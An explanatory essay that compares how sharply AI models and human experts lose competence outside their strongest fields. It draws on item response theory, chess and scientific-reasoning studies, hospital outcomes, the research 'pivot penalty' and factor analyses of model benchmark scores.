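# Whether AI models lose competence outside their strongest fields as sharply as human experts do

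## What it means for competence to fall off at the edge of a field

A field is a body of knowledge and tasks with its own specialists, such as chemistry, and a subfield is a recognised part of it, such as organic chemistry. A person who has spent a career in one subfield expects to do worse in a neighbouring one, and worse still in a distant field. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from text in nearly every field at once, so there is no strong reason to assume in advance, as people often do, that their competence fades in the same places or at the same rate.

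A mathematician studies stochastic partial differential equations, which describe systems under random noise. A colleague asks the mathematician to check a proof in metric geometry, the study of spaces through the distances between their points. The mathematician can follow each line of the logic but has little sense of which "standard" steps often have hidden gaps. The colleague then gives the same proof to a model. Should the colleague discount the model's verdict as heavily as the mathematician's?

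In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) gave four AI systems ten unpublished research problems, each from a different area of mathematics. They recruited 30 specialists to referee the proofs, with at least two from the relevant area on every solution. One system solved the problem in stochastic partial differential equations by a novel route that impressed the referees, but no system made substantial progress on the metric geometry problem. Because there was only one problem per area, this apparent steep drop between two branches of mathematics could mean either that the systems were weak in metric geometry or that this problem was harder than the others for anyone who tried it.

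Falloff is the loss of performance, relative to a field's own experts, as a person or model moves away from their strongest field. Measuring it also requires a number for the distance between fields, based on how little two fields share, for example in the journals they cite or the skills they require.

### Cliffs, slopes and holes

"Sharp" falloff can mean a cliff, a steep slope or a scatter of holes, and each calls for different precautions.

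A cliff means that performance stays high up to the boundary of a field and collapses just beyond it. Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987), in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, described expert systems this way. Those programs used if-then rules that engineers had collected from human specialists, and outside the rules they "fall off precipitously". For example, a program for skin diseases might diagnose measles in an old car with reddish spots. Lenat and Feigenbaum thought people's competence declines more gradually because they can fall back on weaker, more general knowledge. An engineer with an unfamiliar circuit can try general electronics, then the handbook, then switching the circuit off and on again. They argued from experience with such programs and did not measure people's performance, but their view seems to conflict with the common belief that human experts lose their competence abruptly.

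On a steep slope, performance declines quickly but steadily with distance from the strongest field, without a sudden drop at any point. It is a little worse in a neighbouring subfield and much worse in a remote field. The layers of general knowledge that Lenat and Feigenbaum describe would produce something like this.

When competence has scattered holes, failures occur among successes inside the same subfield, and distance from the strongest field predicts little. This pattern is usually called jaggedness, meaning that results are strong on some tasks and weak on others that look alike to a human observer. The phrase "jagged technological frontier" comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026), a September 2023 working paper that was published in a journal in 2026. The researchers gave realistic tasks to 758 management consultants,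 some with access to OpenAI's GPT-4 and some without. On 18 tasks within the model's abilities, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of the work and did it 25.1% faster. On one further task, which the researchers chose because it lay outside those abilities, consultants with GPT-4 were 19% less likely to reach a correct solution. Because the experiment measured people using a model and included only one task outside the model's abilities, it shows little about where the frontier lies.

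*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) describes the holes in an AI's competence mathematically. Tasks lie along a line. The AI knows the right answer at randomly scattered points and estimates the answers in between. Its expected squared error is zero at a known point and greatest midway between two known points, where it is proportional to the distance between them. The model has no field boundaries. Gans, an economist, compares the uneven gaps to a bridge with one span of 2 metres and one of 8. The average span is 5 metres, but someone walking across spends 80% of the way on the long one, so the average span underfoot is 6.8 metres. Similarly, an average taken over the gaps understates the weakness that a user meets. Doubling the number of supports halves both spans but keeps their proportions, so a better AI can remain just as uneven relative to its average.

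In a small example from within one field, eight chemists answered 600 questions for *ChemExplain* (2026), a benchmark (a standard test set for models) of explanatory reasoning in chemistry. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 made 140 errors, 125 of them on questions that at least five of the chemists got right. A high share was likely, since 94% of all the questions met that standard. Even so, the questions the chemists found hard were only a weak guide to where the model went wrong.

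Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, call jaggedness "an inherently anthropocentric concept" because it is judged against human ability. People are uneven too, and a model with the same peaks and valleys would count as smooth. Their proposal, from Google DeepMind, scores a model on each task by how many human standard deviations it lies above or below the human average, and uses the spread of those scores as an index. In a two-task illustration, Gemini 2.5 Pro was 1.99 standard deviations above the human average in competition mathematics and 1.02 below it in visual puzzles, for an index of 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, had an index of 0.91. Two tasks are far too few to characterise a model. The index also doesn't account for how far apart tasks are, so it could have the same value whether competence drops suddenly,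 declines gradually or has scattered gaps.

For anyone who lets a model evaluate work, how its competence falls off matters about as much as its average competence. If there is a cliff, a supervisor can let the model grade only on the near side of it. If there is a slope, the supervisor can trust the model less the further the work is from its strongest fields. If there are holes, neither rule works unless the model is less confident where it is less competent. That depends on its calibration, the match between how confident an answerer is and how often it is right. A well-calibrated answerer is right on about half of the questions it answers with 50% confidence. In Gans's bridge analogy, good calibration is like being able to see the supports, which lets a walker cross the short spans and stay off the long ones.

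In peer review, a model could be good at checking a paper's logic and still not know what specialists expect of a paper. *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?* (2026) tentatively suggests that a reasonably competent person with a frontier model would probably check the internal logic of economic theory better than a typical referee, since few referees, in its author's experience, read the proofs. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists examined AI reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals, and 54 of their comments faulted the reviews for missing the norms of the field.

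### Telling a weak test-taker from a hard question

Raw scores mix two things, the weakness of the test-taker and the difficulty of the questions. Psychometricians, who study tests statistically, separate them with item response theory. Its standard two-parameter formula gives the probability of a correct answer:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ (theta) is the test-taker's ability, and b is the item difficulty, or how hard the question is for test-takers in general. When the two are equal, the probability of a correct answer is 50%. The remaining term, a, is the question's discrimination. *FoundationalASSIST* (2026) explains that when a school problem has high discrimination, students above the difficulty level almost always succeed and students below it almost always fail. When discrimination is low, the two groups perform alike.

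If a is 1 and a test-taker's ability in field A exceeds the difficulty of its questions by two units, the formula gives a score of 88%. If the questions in field B are one unit harder and the test-taker is equally able there, the score is 73%, and the 15-point drop comes entirely from the questions. A specialist who also scores 88% in A but only 27% in B has θ − b = −1 in B, three units lower than in A. Harder questions explain one of those units, and the other two are a real falloff in ability.

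| Test-taker | Field A | Field B | Total drop | From harder questions | Falloff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally able in both fields | 88% (θ − b = 2) | 73% (θ − b = 1) | 1 unit | 1 unit | none |
| Specialist in A | 88% (θ − b = 2) | 27% (θ − b = −1) | 3 units | 1 unit | 2 units |

The example gives each test-taker a separate ability in each field. If a single statistical dimension, called a general factor, accounted for most of the differences between test-takers, the separate abilities would explain little more.

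This result depends on B's questions being one unit harder, which we can't establish from the specialist's own scores. The specialist would also score 27% if the questions were three units harder and the specialist had lost no competence. We must use B's experts to measure the difference in difficulty. If they score 73% on B's questions while A's experts score 88% on A's, and the two groups are equally good at their own subjects, then B's questions are one unit harder. Measuring falloff in a person or a model therefore requires scores from each field's own experts.

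Some evaluations already work this way. *SciPredict* (2026), a test of predicting the outcomes of experiments in biology, chemistry and physics, matched its human experts to tasks in their own subdomains so that mismatched expertise would not weaken the human baseline. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) tested how well models checked 16 of the proofs that Abouzaid and colleagues had collected, using the 24 errors the specialists had reported as its answer key. However, the formula cannot detect whether one field attracts or trains stronger test-takers than another.

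### Three traps in measuring falloff

Unequal difficulty can lead to the wrong conclusion in the worked example, and correcting for it is harder than it looks in the arithmetic. Estimating difficulty well requires many different test-takers. *FoundationalASSIST* draws on 1.7 million student responses to 2,548 problems. For models, *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that only tens or hundreds of distinct systems may be available, and that testing the same one repeatedly doesn't add test-takers.

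Discrimination can also change the apparent shape. With discrimination set at a = 2, the specialist's three-unit drop in ability takes the score from 98% to 12%. With a = 0.5, the same drop takes it from 73% to 38%. The same loss of ability can therefore look sharp on one set of questions and mild on another. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), which treats safe responses as correct answers, found that discrimination varied roughly tenfold within each of eight benchmarks.

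Blind guessing earns 25% on questions with four options, so a score of 27% would be almost no evidence of how far a test-taker's ability falls below the difficulty of the questions. The worked example therefore needs open answers. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, found 31 models bunched between 24.2% and 27.3% on a hard subset of MMLU, a multiple-choice test across dozens of subjects. The difficulty of a question can also vary between test-takers. Li cites earlier work comparing descendants of two model families, Llama and Qwen. In five of six benchmarks, the two groups differed greatly on more than a third of the questions, even at equal total scores.

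Selection can also distort comparisons, when a test keeps questions because some group failed them. Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 expert-level questions, admitted only questions that leading models had failed. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* that the models' low scores are "partially by design". GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 science questions, selects questions based on people's answers instead. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), it keeps a question only if both expert annotators answered correctly and most of the skilled non-experts did not. Comparing those same annotators on those same questions would show a sharp drop from experts to non-experts, but much of that drop would result from how the questions were chosen.

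Li measured the effect on models by simulating panels that vote on which questions to keep. A model's vote matters only for borderline questions, which stay in if the model fails them and drop out if it solves them. Being on a panel of eight lowered a member's score by about 4.1 points on BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark, and 6.5 on MMLU. With 96 members, the loss on BigCodeBench shrank to 0.4 points. Filtering can also make comparisons between models less reliable. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021), filtering two language-inference test sets against strong models left every model scoring between about 35% and 45%, close enough that a handful of answers could change the ranking.

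A final problem is how to measure the distance between fields. Departments, journals and citations record how people have organised knowledge, and a model's knowledge may be organised differently. Lenat and Feigenbaum called "closeness of subject matter" an imperfect predictor of which knowledge will help with a problem. In the refereed proofs, the systems tended to do best where a problem resembled results in the literature. Three of the four solved the problem in discrete geometry, all by translating a proof that the problem's contributor had published for an analogous problem. For a model, then, the distance to the nearest published argument may matter more than the distance to the nearest department. A plot of its accuracy against human distances could look flat or uneven even if accuracy fell steeply with some other distance that nobody had measured.

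## How human experts perform outside their specialty

The standard explanation of why human experts do worse outside their specialty begins with memory. In the early 1970s, the psychologists William Chase and Herbert Simon showed chess players a position for a few seconds, then asked them to rebuild it. Masters put the pieces back in larger groups than weaker players did. Chase and Simon concluded that years of practice fill long-term memory with "chunks", small groups of pieces that a player recognises at a glance. Chassy and Gobet (2011), in *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge*, explain that a chunk holds at most five or six pieces, and that some chunks are linked to useful information, such as which kinds of move tend to work in that sort of position. On this theory, a master can hold no more items in mind than a beginner, but each of the master's items is a whole group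 of pieces. Estimates of how many chunks a grandmaster needs, all from computer simulations of the recall task, range from 10,000 to 300,000.

The theory predicts that randomly shuffling the pieces will remove most of a master's advantage, because few familiar groups survive. This is what happens, and *Recall of Briefly Presented Chess Positions and Its Relation to Chess Skill* describes the same pattern in many other kinds of expertise. But *Experts’ memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise* (Sala and Gobet, 2016) pooled studies from diverse fields and found a moderate correlation between expertise and recall of random material. The theory can account for this, because a few small chunks turn up by chance even on a shuffled board.

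Some of an expert's knowledge transfers to unfamiliar problems far better than the rest. Chassy and Gobet distinguish knowledge with one use from knowledge with many. A memorised sequence of chess opening moves has one use, because each move fits only one exact position, while principles, strategies and tactical ideas have many. To measure single-use knowledge, they analysed 76,562 games from 2008 and found the move at which a player first departed from published opening theory. Stronger players departed later, and the researchers estimate that a master has memorised about 100,000 opening moves. Those moves don't help in an opening the master has never studied, but the tactical ideas still apply. Lenat and Feigenbaum's engineer is in much the same position with the unfamiliar circuit.

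In 1901 the psychologists Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth proposed that a skill carries over to a new field only as far as the two fields share components. *No level up!* (Gobet, Johnston and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a pianist, who can use music theory to understand a violin concerto but can't play it without a great deal of further training. Very little carries over when the fields share almost nothing. For example, chess players plan many moves ahead but do no better than non-players on the Tower of London, a puzzle psychologists use to test planning.

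Stored patterns may also do harm outside the field where a person learned them, because an expert who sees a familiar pattern that isn't there is worse off than one who sees none. *Getting a balance between generalisation and specialisation in mental health services*, an article that defends general psychiatric services, cites evidence that specialists "pull" cases towards their own specialism and think less flexibly.

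### Chess players outside their openings

Shuffled boards are an extreme test because nobody plays from such positions. A fairer test keeps the position realistic and changes only whether the player knows its type. Chess allows this because strong players specialise in particular openings, and each opening leads to its own sort of position later in the game. In *Specialization effect and its influence on memory and problem solving*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2009) recruited players, from candidate masters to grandmasters, who specialised in one of two openings. Elo ratings, which rank players by their results, made it possible to compare specialists of equal general strength. Every player saw positions from both openings and neutral positions that were hard to trace to any opening. One task was to recall the position, and the other was to solve a problem in it.

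The design avoids the difficulty problem from the previous section because each opening was one group's specialty and outside the other's. Hard positions therefore could not be mistaken for a weakness in the players.

With one exception, every player did best on chess positions from the opening they specialized in. In both recall and problem solving, they performed on those positions at about the level of players one standard deviation (200 Elo points) stronger in general skill. A player with a 200-point lead has a 75.8% chance of winning a game. Chassy and Gobet write that a grandmaster outside her specialty plays at the level of a master.

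We can express this in item response theory by treating a chess problem as an opponent with a fixed rating. With discrimination set at 1, a gap of 200 points is then about 1.14 units of ability. A player who solves 73% of the problems from a familiar opening would solve about 46% of equally hard ones from an unfamiliar opening. That is a large loss for a change of opening within the same game, though it is much smaller than the two units the imaginary specialist lost in the earlier example. It also leaves the player far above the ordinary competitor, since masters start at a rating of 2200, three and a half standard deviations above the average of 1500.

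The players also searched more deeply and narrowly in their own openings, following a few candidate moves a long way. In the other opening they looked at more candidates and followed each less far. The chunk theory would predict this, because a player who recognises the position already knows which two or three moves deserve attention, while one who doesn't must spend time finding them. Bilalić and colleagues concluded that how an expert tackles a problem depends more on familiarity with that type of problem than on general-purpose strategy, and they doubted that context-free strategies would be worth teaching to future experts.

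Chess may overstate how much experts lose outside their specialty, because so much of a chess player's knowledge has only one use. The experiment also compared only two conditions, inside the specialty and outside it, so it shows how large the drop is but not whether performance falls suddenly or gradually.

### Political scientists, chemists and psychologists

Recognition helps less in research, because a scientist's problems are new by definition. In an experiment by the psychologist James Voss and colleagues, published in 1983, participants imagined that they ran the Soviet agriculture ministry and had to raise crop yields that had been low for several years. Schunn and Anderson (1999) summarise the results in *The Generality/Specificity of Expertise in Scientific Reasoning*. The participants were political scientists who studied the Soviet Union, political scientists who studied other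 places such as Latin America, chemistry faculty, and undergraduates taking a course on Soviet domestic policy.

Both groups of political scientists spent a long time working out what the problem was, then proposed a few abstract solutions. The chemists and the undergraduates quickly proposed many concrete ones. Only the Soviet specialists backed their solutions with long chains of argument. The Latin America specialists approached the problem in the same way but soon ran out of supporting reasons. Despite their years in research, the chemists performed no differently from the undergraduates. Schunn and Anderson point out that the chemists may have had the relevant skills but lacked the knowledge to use them on this problem.

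In a similar study from 1993, Jan Maarten Schraagen asked people to design an experiment for Coca-Cola's manufacturer to find out what people taste when they drink it. Psychologists from other areas worked as systematically as the specialists in sensory psychology, and more systematically than the students. Both groups of psychologists ran through the planned study in their heads and refined the design step by step. But other sensory psychologists rated the specialists' designs much higher. The outsiders' designs were logical but unlikely to work, for practical reasons that someone in the field would have known.

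Schunn and Anderson built a task that came closer to ordinary science and let people learn from their results. Participants had to discover which of two theories explained the spacing effect, the finding that people remember material better when they leave longer gaps between study sessions. According to one theory, the surroundings and mood in which people study drift over time, so spaced sessions attach a memory to more varied cues. According to the other, the mind adjusts how quickly it forgets an item to how often the item has appeared before. A computer program offered six variables to set, such as the number of repetitions and the delay before the test. For up to 40 minutes, participants repeatedly designed an experiment, predicted its results and saw simulated results.

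Four of the participants were cognitive psychologists who studied memory. They averaged 41 journal articles and 20 publications on memory. Six were social and developmental psychologists with similarly strong careers, who averaged 36 journal articles but only 1.5 publications on memory. The other 30 were undergraduates, grouped by their scores on a mathematics admissions test.

| Measure | Memory researchers (4) | Other psychologists (6) | Undergraduates, higher maths scores (14) | Undergraduates, lower maths scores (16) |
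|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned the theories while designing experiments | 100% | 100% | 64% | 6% |
| Broke general rules for choosing values, average rate | 0% | 0% | 38% | 33% |
| Drew correct conclusions about single variables | 94% | 82% | 78% | 73% |
| Ran an experiment whose results were all above 90% or all below 10% | 0% | 17% | 14% | 25% |
| Experiments run, average | 2.8 | 4.8 | 5.6 | 5.7 |

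Schunn and Anderson had sorted the skills in advance into general ones, useful in most sciences, and ones specific to memory research. On the ten general skills, the memory researchers and the other psychologists were equally good, and far better than the undergraduates. On the three specific skills, the memory researchers outperformed both other groups, and the other psychologists did no better than the undergraduates. For instance, the other psychologists didn't know that the gaps between study sessions should cover the same range as the delay before the test, which is where one of the theories makes its most telling predictions.

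So in the neighbouring subfield, one part of the experts' skill fell to a novice's level, another part did not fall at all, and their results fell by an amount in between. All four memory researchers worked out that the theory about surroundings was wrong, but far fewer of the other participants did. The outsiders did seem to adapt by running more experiments and simpler ones, which is sensible for someone unsure of the subject.

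The study had so few experts that the 17% in the table is one psychologist out of six, and the researchers marked differences as notable at p < 0.2, a much looser statistical threshold than usual. The finding that general skills carry over intact is also weakened by how easy some of those skills were for any working scientist to show. Participants got credit for using a theory if they only mentioned one in passing, and both groups of psychologists scored near the maximum, so the test would not have detected a modest loss among the outsiders. One could also object that social and cognitive psychologists are hardly in different fields. Schunn and Anderson reply that the two groups attend different conferences, publish in different core journals and ask different questions, even if they share a building.

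The chess researchers and the psychologists who studied scientists draw nearly opposite lessons about general skill. Schunn and Anderson suggest that the difference lies in the tasks. Chess players can't search far enough ahead to do without recognising patterns, which they learn from experience. In a scientific discovery there may be little to recognise, so general methods matter more. They add that their own task left out much of what a specialist needs, such as knowledge of earlier theories and experiments. If they are right, the same expert could do much worse on one kind of task in a neighbouring field but only slightly worse on another. For example, knowing to check whether an experiment has a control group should help in both fields, while knowing that a particular measure never works in practice should help mainly in the expert's own.

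### Hospital specialists outside their specialty

Hospital specialists often treat patients whose illness belongs to a different specialty. Weingarten, Lloyd and colleagues studied 5,112 admissions at six hospitals around Cleveland, Ohio, in *Do subspecialists working outside of their specialty provide less efficient and lower-quality care ...?* (2002). The 301 doctors in the study treated patients with pneumonia, a heart attack, heart failure or bleeding in the upper digestive tract. Specialists working outside their specialty cared for a quarter of these patients.

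After adjusting for how ill patients were, those under an out-of-specialty doctor stayed in hospital 23% longer for heart failure, 22% longer for bleeding and 14% longer for pneumonia than those under a doctor from the right specialty. They were also more likely to die in hospital (odds ratio 1.46). If 5% of patients died under the right specialist, for example, about 7% would die under the wrong one. The result for deaths only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.047), and the evidence on length of stay is stronger.

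Patients of specialists working outside their specialty stayed 15% to 18% longer than patients of general internists, doctors who treat adult illness of all kinds. If the specialists had simply fallen back on general medical knowledge, they should have done about as well as the generalists. One explanation is that general internists regularly treat ordinary pneumonia and heart failure, while a kidney specialist, say, gets little practice with them. Specialists' tendency to look for patterns familiar from their own field could add to the difference. Some of these doctors may also have kept patients longer out of caution, in which case a longer stay is a drawback but not quite an error.

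Patients were not randomly assigned to doctors. In Hospital Peer Review's *Restrict subspecialists to their own field or risk quality problems* (2002), the health-care consultant Martin Merry said that many physicians practice outside their specialty because they aren't busy enough in it. If the less busy physicians were also less able, their patients would have done worse in any specialty, and the study would overstate how much worse doctors perform outside their own, even after adjusting for how ill the patients were.

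*Do Specialists Improve Outcomes for Hospitalized Patients?* (2020), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, describes how the economist Joseph Doyle addressed part of the problem. He studied older Americans who came in through the emergency department with heart failure. Using differences in which doctors were available, he found that care by specialists cost more and reduced deaths. This supports a real benefit from having the right specialist, although it doesn't separate specialists in other fields from generalists.

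A much smaller study, *The Diagnostic Yield of the Multidisciplinary Discussion in Patients With COVID-19 Pneumonia*, compared doctors on the same 27 cases, so differences between patients can't explain why their accuracy differed. A doctor who was not a lung specialist reached the right diagnosis in 41% of cases, a lung specialist in 74% and a radiologist in 77%. With so few cases, the ranges of uncertainty are wide, at roughly 25% to 59% for the non-specialist and 55% to 86% for the lung specialist. The gap between those two doctors is about as large as the one in the chess illustration (73% against 46%), though they may differ in more than their specialty.

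### The pivot penalty in research

Each of these studies compares a few groups at fixed distances. Tracking how performance changes as the distance grows requires a numerical measure of distance and a very large sample of people. Ryan Hill and colleagues had both in *The pivot penalty in research* (*Nature*, 2025). They analysed 25.8 million papers and 1.7 million patents from 1970 to 2015 to see how the impact of researchers' work changes when it moves away from what they have done before.

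For papers, the measure uses the journals that researchers cite. Count how often a researcher's earlier papers cite each journal, and write the counts as a list of numbers, u. Do the same for the new paper to get a second list, v. The size of the move is one minus the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

distance = 1 − (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The distance is 0 if the new paper cites the same journals in the same proportions as the researcher's earlier papers, and 1 if it cites none of them. For example, if the earlier references were split evenly between journals A and B, a new paper that cites only B is at a distance of 0.29, and one that cites B and C equally is at 0.5.

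Hill and colleagues counted how often a paper was among the 5% most cited in its field and year. The rate fell from 7.4% for the smallest moves to 2.2% for the largest. Impact also fell steeply with larger moves in patents, and the penalty has grown over the decades.

The threefold drop is so large partly because the measure counts only papers at the top of the range. When a whole distribution moves down a little, the share above a high threshold shrinks a lot. If success followed a bell curve of the same width at every distance from a researcher's earlier work, a downward shift of less than 0.6 standard deviations would take the rate from 7.4% to 2.2%. The typical paper by researchers who moved far from their earlier work would still do better than more than a quarter of the papers by those who stayed close to theirs.

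The comparison is also between different people, and those who make large moves may differ in ability or circumstances from those who don't. When Hill and colleagues compared each researcher's larger moves only with the same researcher's smaller ones, the slope was much shallower. This is a better estimate of what one person loses by moving, and it suggests that much of the headline decline reflects differences between researchers rather than the effect of moving.

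*Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent*, an independent study, also found some effect within a single career. It followed biomedical researchers over time and found that when a researcher became one standard deviation more specialised, their papers received 25.7% more citations on average. The reward shrank as careers went on, but specialising did no harm at any career stage the study covered. Specialisation differs from distance, however, because a researcher can become more specialised without moving into a new area.

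### Citations are not competence

Citations record only what other scientists noticed and used, and those scientists may overlook good work by a newcomer who has no name in the field, few friends there, and perhaps no idea which journal its specialists read. Hill and colleagues tested for this by comparing papers within the same journal, which had reached the same readership. The slope became only 26% less steep.

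The 26% could overstate or understate the share of the penalty due to reputation. Journals select for quality, and weaker papers tend to end up in weaker journals, so comparing papers within one journal also removes some real differences in competence. But readers of the same journal can still prefer names they know, which would leave part of the reputation effect in the remaining slope. The test shows little more than that the choice of journal is unlikely to explain most of the penalty.

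Applicants to doctoral programs have hardly any reputation to lose, yet *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found that those who wanted to change discipline already faced a penalty in admissions. This counts against the idea that established scientists suffer only from a loss of standing when they change fields. The study also has suggestive evidence that a recommendation letter from someone who publishes in the new discipline removed roughly three quarters of the penalty. A letter doesn't teach the applicant anything, so much of the penalty may come from evaluators' doubts. But applicants who can get such a letter may also have already worked in the new field and know more about it. Those who changed discipline and enrolled were less likely to graduate and no more likely to have an exceptional impact later, which is harder to attribute to prejudice in admissions.

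Kao and Reinstein (2025), in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*, report a reviewer's doubts about an earlier version of Hill and colleagues' paper. One was that it measured distance by journals rather than fields. The formula treats any two journals as equally different, so a chemist who stopped citing one organic chemistry journal and cited only its closest rival would score a distance of 1, the same as a chemist who took up medieval history. Real reference lists are longer and more mixed, but the formula must still overstate the size of some moves. The reviewer also suggested that the benefits of a move might appear only after several years, once the researcher has learned the new field, in which case the first papers after the move would understate them.

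People also choose when to move, and a scientist whose work is going badly has more reason to leave. In that case, the poor results cause the move instead of following from it. *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* offers this as one possible reason why, in roughly the first dozen years of their careers, the scientists who published most switched topics less than others did. Later on they switched more, which doesn't look like a simple penalty for leaving one's field, although this comparison used the number of papers, not their quality.

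Comparing researchers with themselves accounts for lasting differences between people, but not for a bad patch that prompts someone to leave a field. Hill and colleagues therefore also looked at unexpected events that pushed researchers out of an area or drew them into a new one, including the COVID-19 pandemic. Researchers who moved because of these events still faced a substantial penalty. A researcher in a field near virology who took up coronavirus work in 2020 was probably not doing so because their earlier work was failing, though a rush into one crowded subject is also an unusual kind of move.

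Other features of the data would make the penalty look too small. Researchers who change field can read for a year first, find a collaborator who knows the area, and drop the project if it fails. An expert who must give an opinion on an unfamiliar problem the same day can do none of these things. The chess players and the psychologists in the simulated laboratory are closer to that expert's situation than researchers who publish in a new field.

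In an editorial on the finding, *Nature* called for more encouragement of researchers who explore new fields, according to Academica's higher-education news summary, *We must address the “pivot penalty” that affects researchers exploring new fields*. Better incentives could offset the penalty for changing fields and might persuade readers to take newcomers seriously, but they would not supply the practical knowledge that Schraagen's outsiders lacked.

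### A slope, with a steep first step

Of the three shapes, a slope fits the human evidence best, with nothing like the sudden collapse of an expert system. In the pivot data, impact declines progressively across the range of distances. Performance on the Soviet agriculture problem fell into roughly three levels: specialists at the top, political scientists from other areas partway down, and chemists level with undergraduates.

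Knowledge specific to one field stops helping as soon as an expert leaves it. A social psychologist, for example, was no better than a student at skills specific to memory research. General methods carry over to neighboring fields almost intact, though the tests showing this were easy, and they seem to lose most of their value only in fields so remote that the expert lacks the facts needed to apply them. The common belief that experts are sharply worse outside their fields is therefore about right for tasks that depend on field-specific knowledge but mostly wrong for tasks that depend on general methods.

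The evidence fits less well with the idea that experts' weaknesses are mainly scattered gaps. All but one of the chess players did best in their own opening, so performance followed the boundary of the specialty for nearly every player. Experts surely have gaps within their specialties too, but none of these studies tested for them.

A sudden drop in competence is harder to rule out for any one person than for experts as a group. If each researcher's competence collapsed at a different distance from their specialty, with those distances spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average over millions of papers would still be a straight line. Ruling this out would require testing the same experts in their own field, a neighbouring one and several more remote ones, and comparing them with each field's own specialists. The chess experiment did this for two openings, but the larger studies did not follow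 the same people through a series of tests.

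## Whether models' scores in different fields rise and fall together

Human specialists' rankings change with the subject. In the chess experiment, each group did better than the other in its own opening. If AI models specialised in the same way, one model would score higher in chemistry and another in law.

On leaderboards, a model that beats its rivals on one benchmark tends to beat them on most others too. People show a similar pattern. In 1904, Charles Spearman observed that those who do well on one mental test tend to do well on the rest, and he proposed a general factor behind all the tests. The correlations between models' benchmark scores are not enough on their own to show that a model's competence hardly depends on the field.

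### How principal component analysis works

Principal component analysis is the usual way to find out how many separate dimensions a table of scores contains. The table has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The analyst first subtracts each column's average, so that each score shows how far a model is above or below average, and usually rescales the columns to have equal variance. The first component is the weighted sum of the columns that varies most across models. The second is the weighted sum that varies most while being uncorrelated with the first, and so on until there are as many components as benchmarks. If the first one or two account for most of the variance, the analyst can drop the rest and lose little information.

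The first component's share of the variance depends on how strongly the benchmarks correlate. If K benchmarks all correlate with one another at r, then:

share = (1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

The largest component would account for 8% of the variance if the twelve benchmarks were unrelated, and 81% if every pair correlated at 0.79. Random numbers also produce a largest component, so analysts often keep only the components that are larger than those from random tables of the same size, a check called parallel analysis. Factor analysis, a related method, first sets aside the variance specific to each benchmark and describes only what the benchmarks share, so its percentages are not directly comparable with those from principal components.

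*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance in 156 models' scores on ten standard benchmarks. In people, the first component typically accounts for 40% to 60%, as Krakauer notes in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026).

### Eight subjects in one exam

Benchmarks differ in format as well as subject, so a single exam that covers many subjects better isolates the effect of subject. Humanity's Last Exam, which admitted only questions that leading models had failed, has eight categories of questions, from mathematics and chemistry to the humanities. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (Sharma, Nadela and Matteson, 2026) examines whether those categories measure separate abilities.

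They gave 37 models the 513 text-only multiple-choice questions, about a fifth of the exam, and kept the 29 that gave usable answers to at least 95%. They dropped 85 questions that no model got right, which left 428. They then described each question by which of the 29 models answered it correctly and ran the principal component analysis on the questions. If chemistry drew on an ability of its own, the same models would tend to solve many of the chemistry questions, and those questions would end up close together.

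Subject labels explained 3.5% of the variance in the first three components. Chance would produce some clustering, so Sharma and colleagues simulated 500 exams in which each artificial model had only one ability. In those exams, labels explained 3.1% of the variance on average, and more than 4.2% in only one exam in twenty. The observed 3.5% is below that cutoff, so it is not evidence of separate abilities.

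To check whether the test could have found distinct abilities if they existed, the researchers also simulated models with two or three of them. When these abilities correlated at 0.8, the test detected them in 79% of the simulated exams, but at 0.9 it did so in only about a third. Clearly distinct abilities are therefore unlikely, but the test could easily have missed slightly distinct ones. In a second check, the researchers removed the general factor and compared pairs of questions. Pairs from the same subject were hardly more alike than pairs from different subjects.

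A third check gave evidence against a single ability. Sharma and colleagues ranked the models by accuracy in each subject and compared the rankings. The median correlation between two subjects' rankings was 0.43. A single ability would give 0.68 on average, and fewer than one in a hundred of the simulated single-ability exams gave a figure as low as 0.43. In the simulations, that figure was typical of abilities that correlate at 0.5 to 0.6, which the first test would almost always have detected. The researchers conclude that the subjects do not behave as separate abilities, although rankings shift somewhat from one to another. The results may differ because the first test is worse at detecting many small, unrelated departures from a single ability, such as one model's weakness in physics and another's in chemistry. The simulations didn't test this, because they sorted the eight subjects into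 only two or three blocks.

The exam also measures the best models poorly. A question is most informative about models that have an even chance of getting it right, and the 428 questions are most informative about models of middling ability. Precision drops sharply in the ability range of the two or three strongest models, such as Claude Opus 4.7. Newer models will tend to fall in that range too, so the study is least informative about the models people are most likely to trust with expert work.

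### Agreement across whole benchmarks

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared how different benchmarks rank the same models. The median rank correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories, so rankings agreed only a little less across categories than within them. However, the categories (mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other") were broad and described types of task as much as fields. Some pairs of benchmarks had as few as five models in common.

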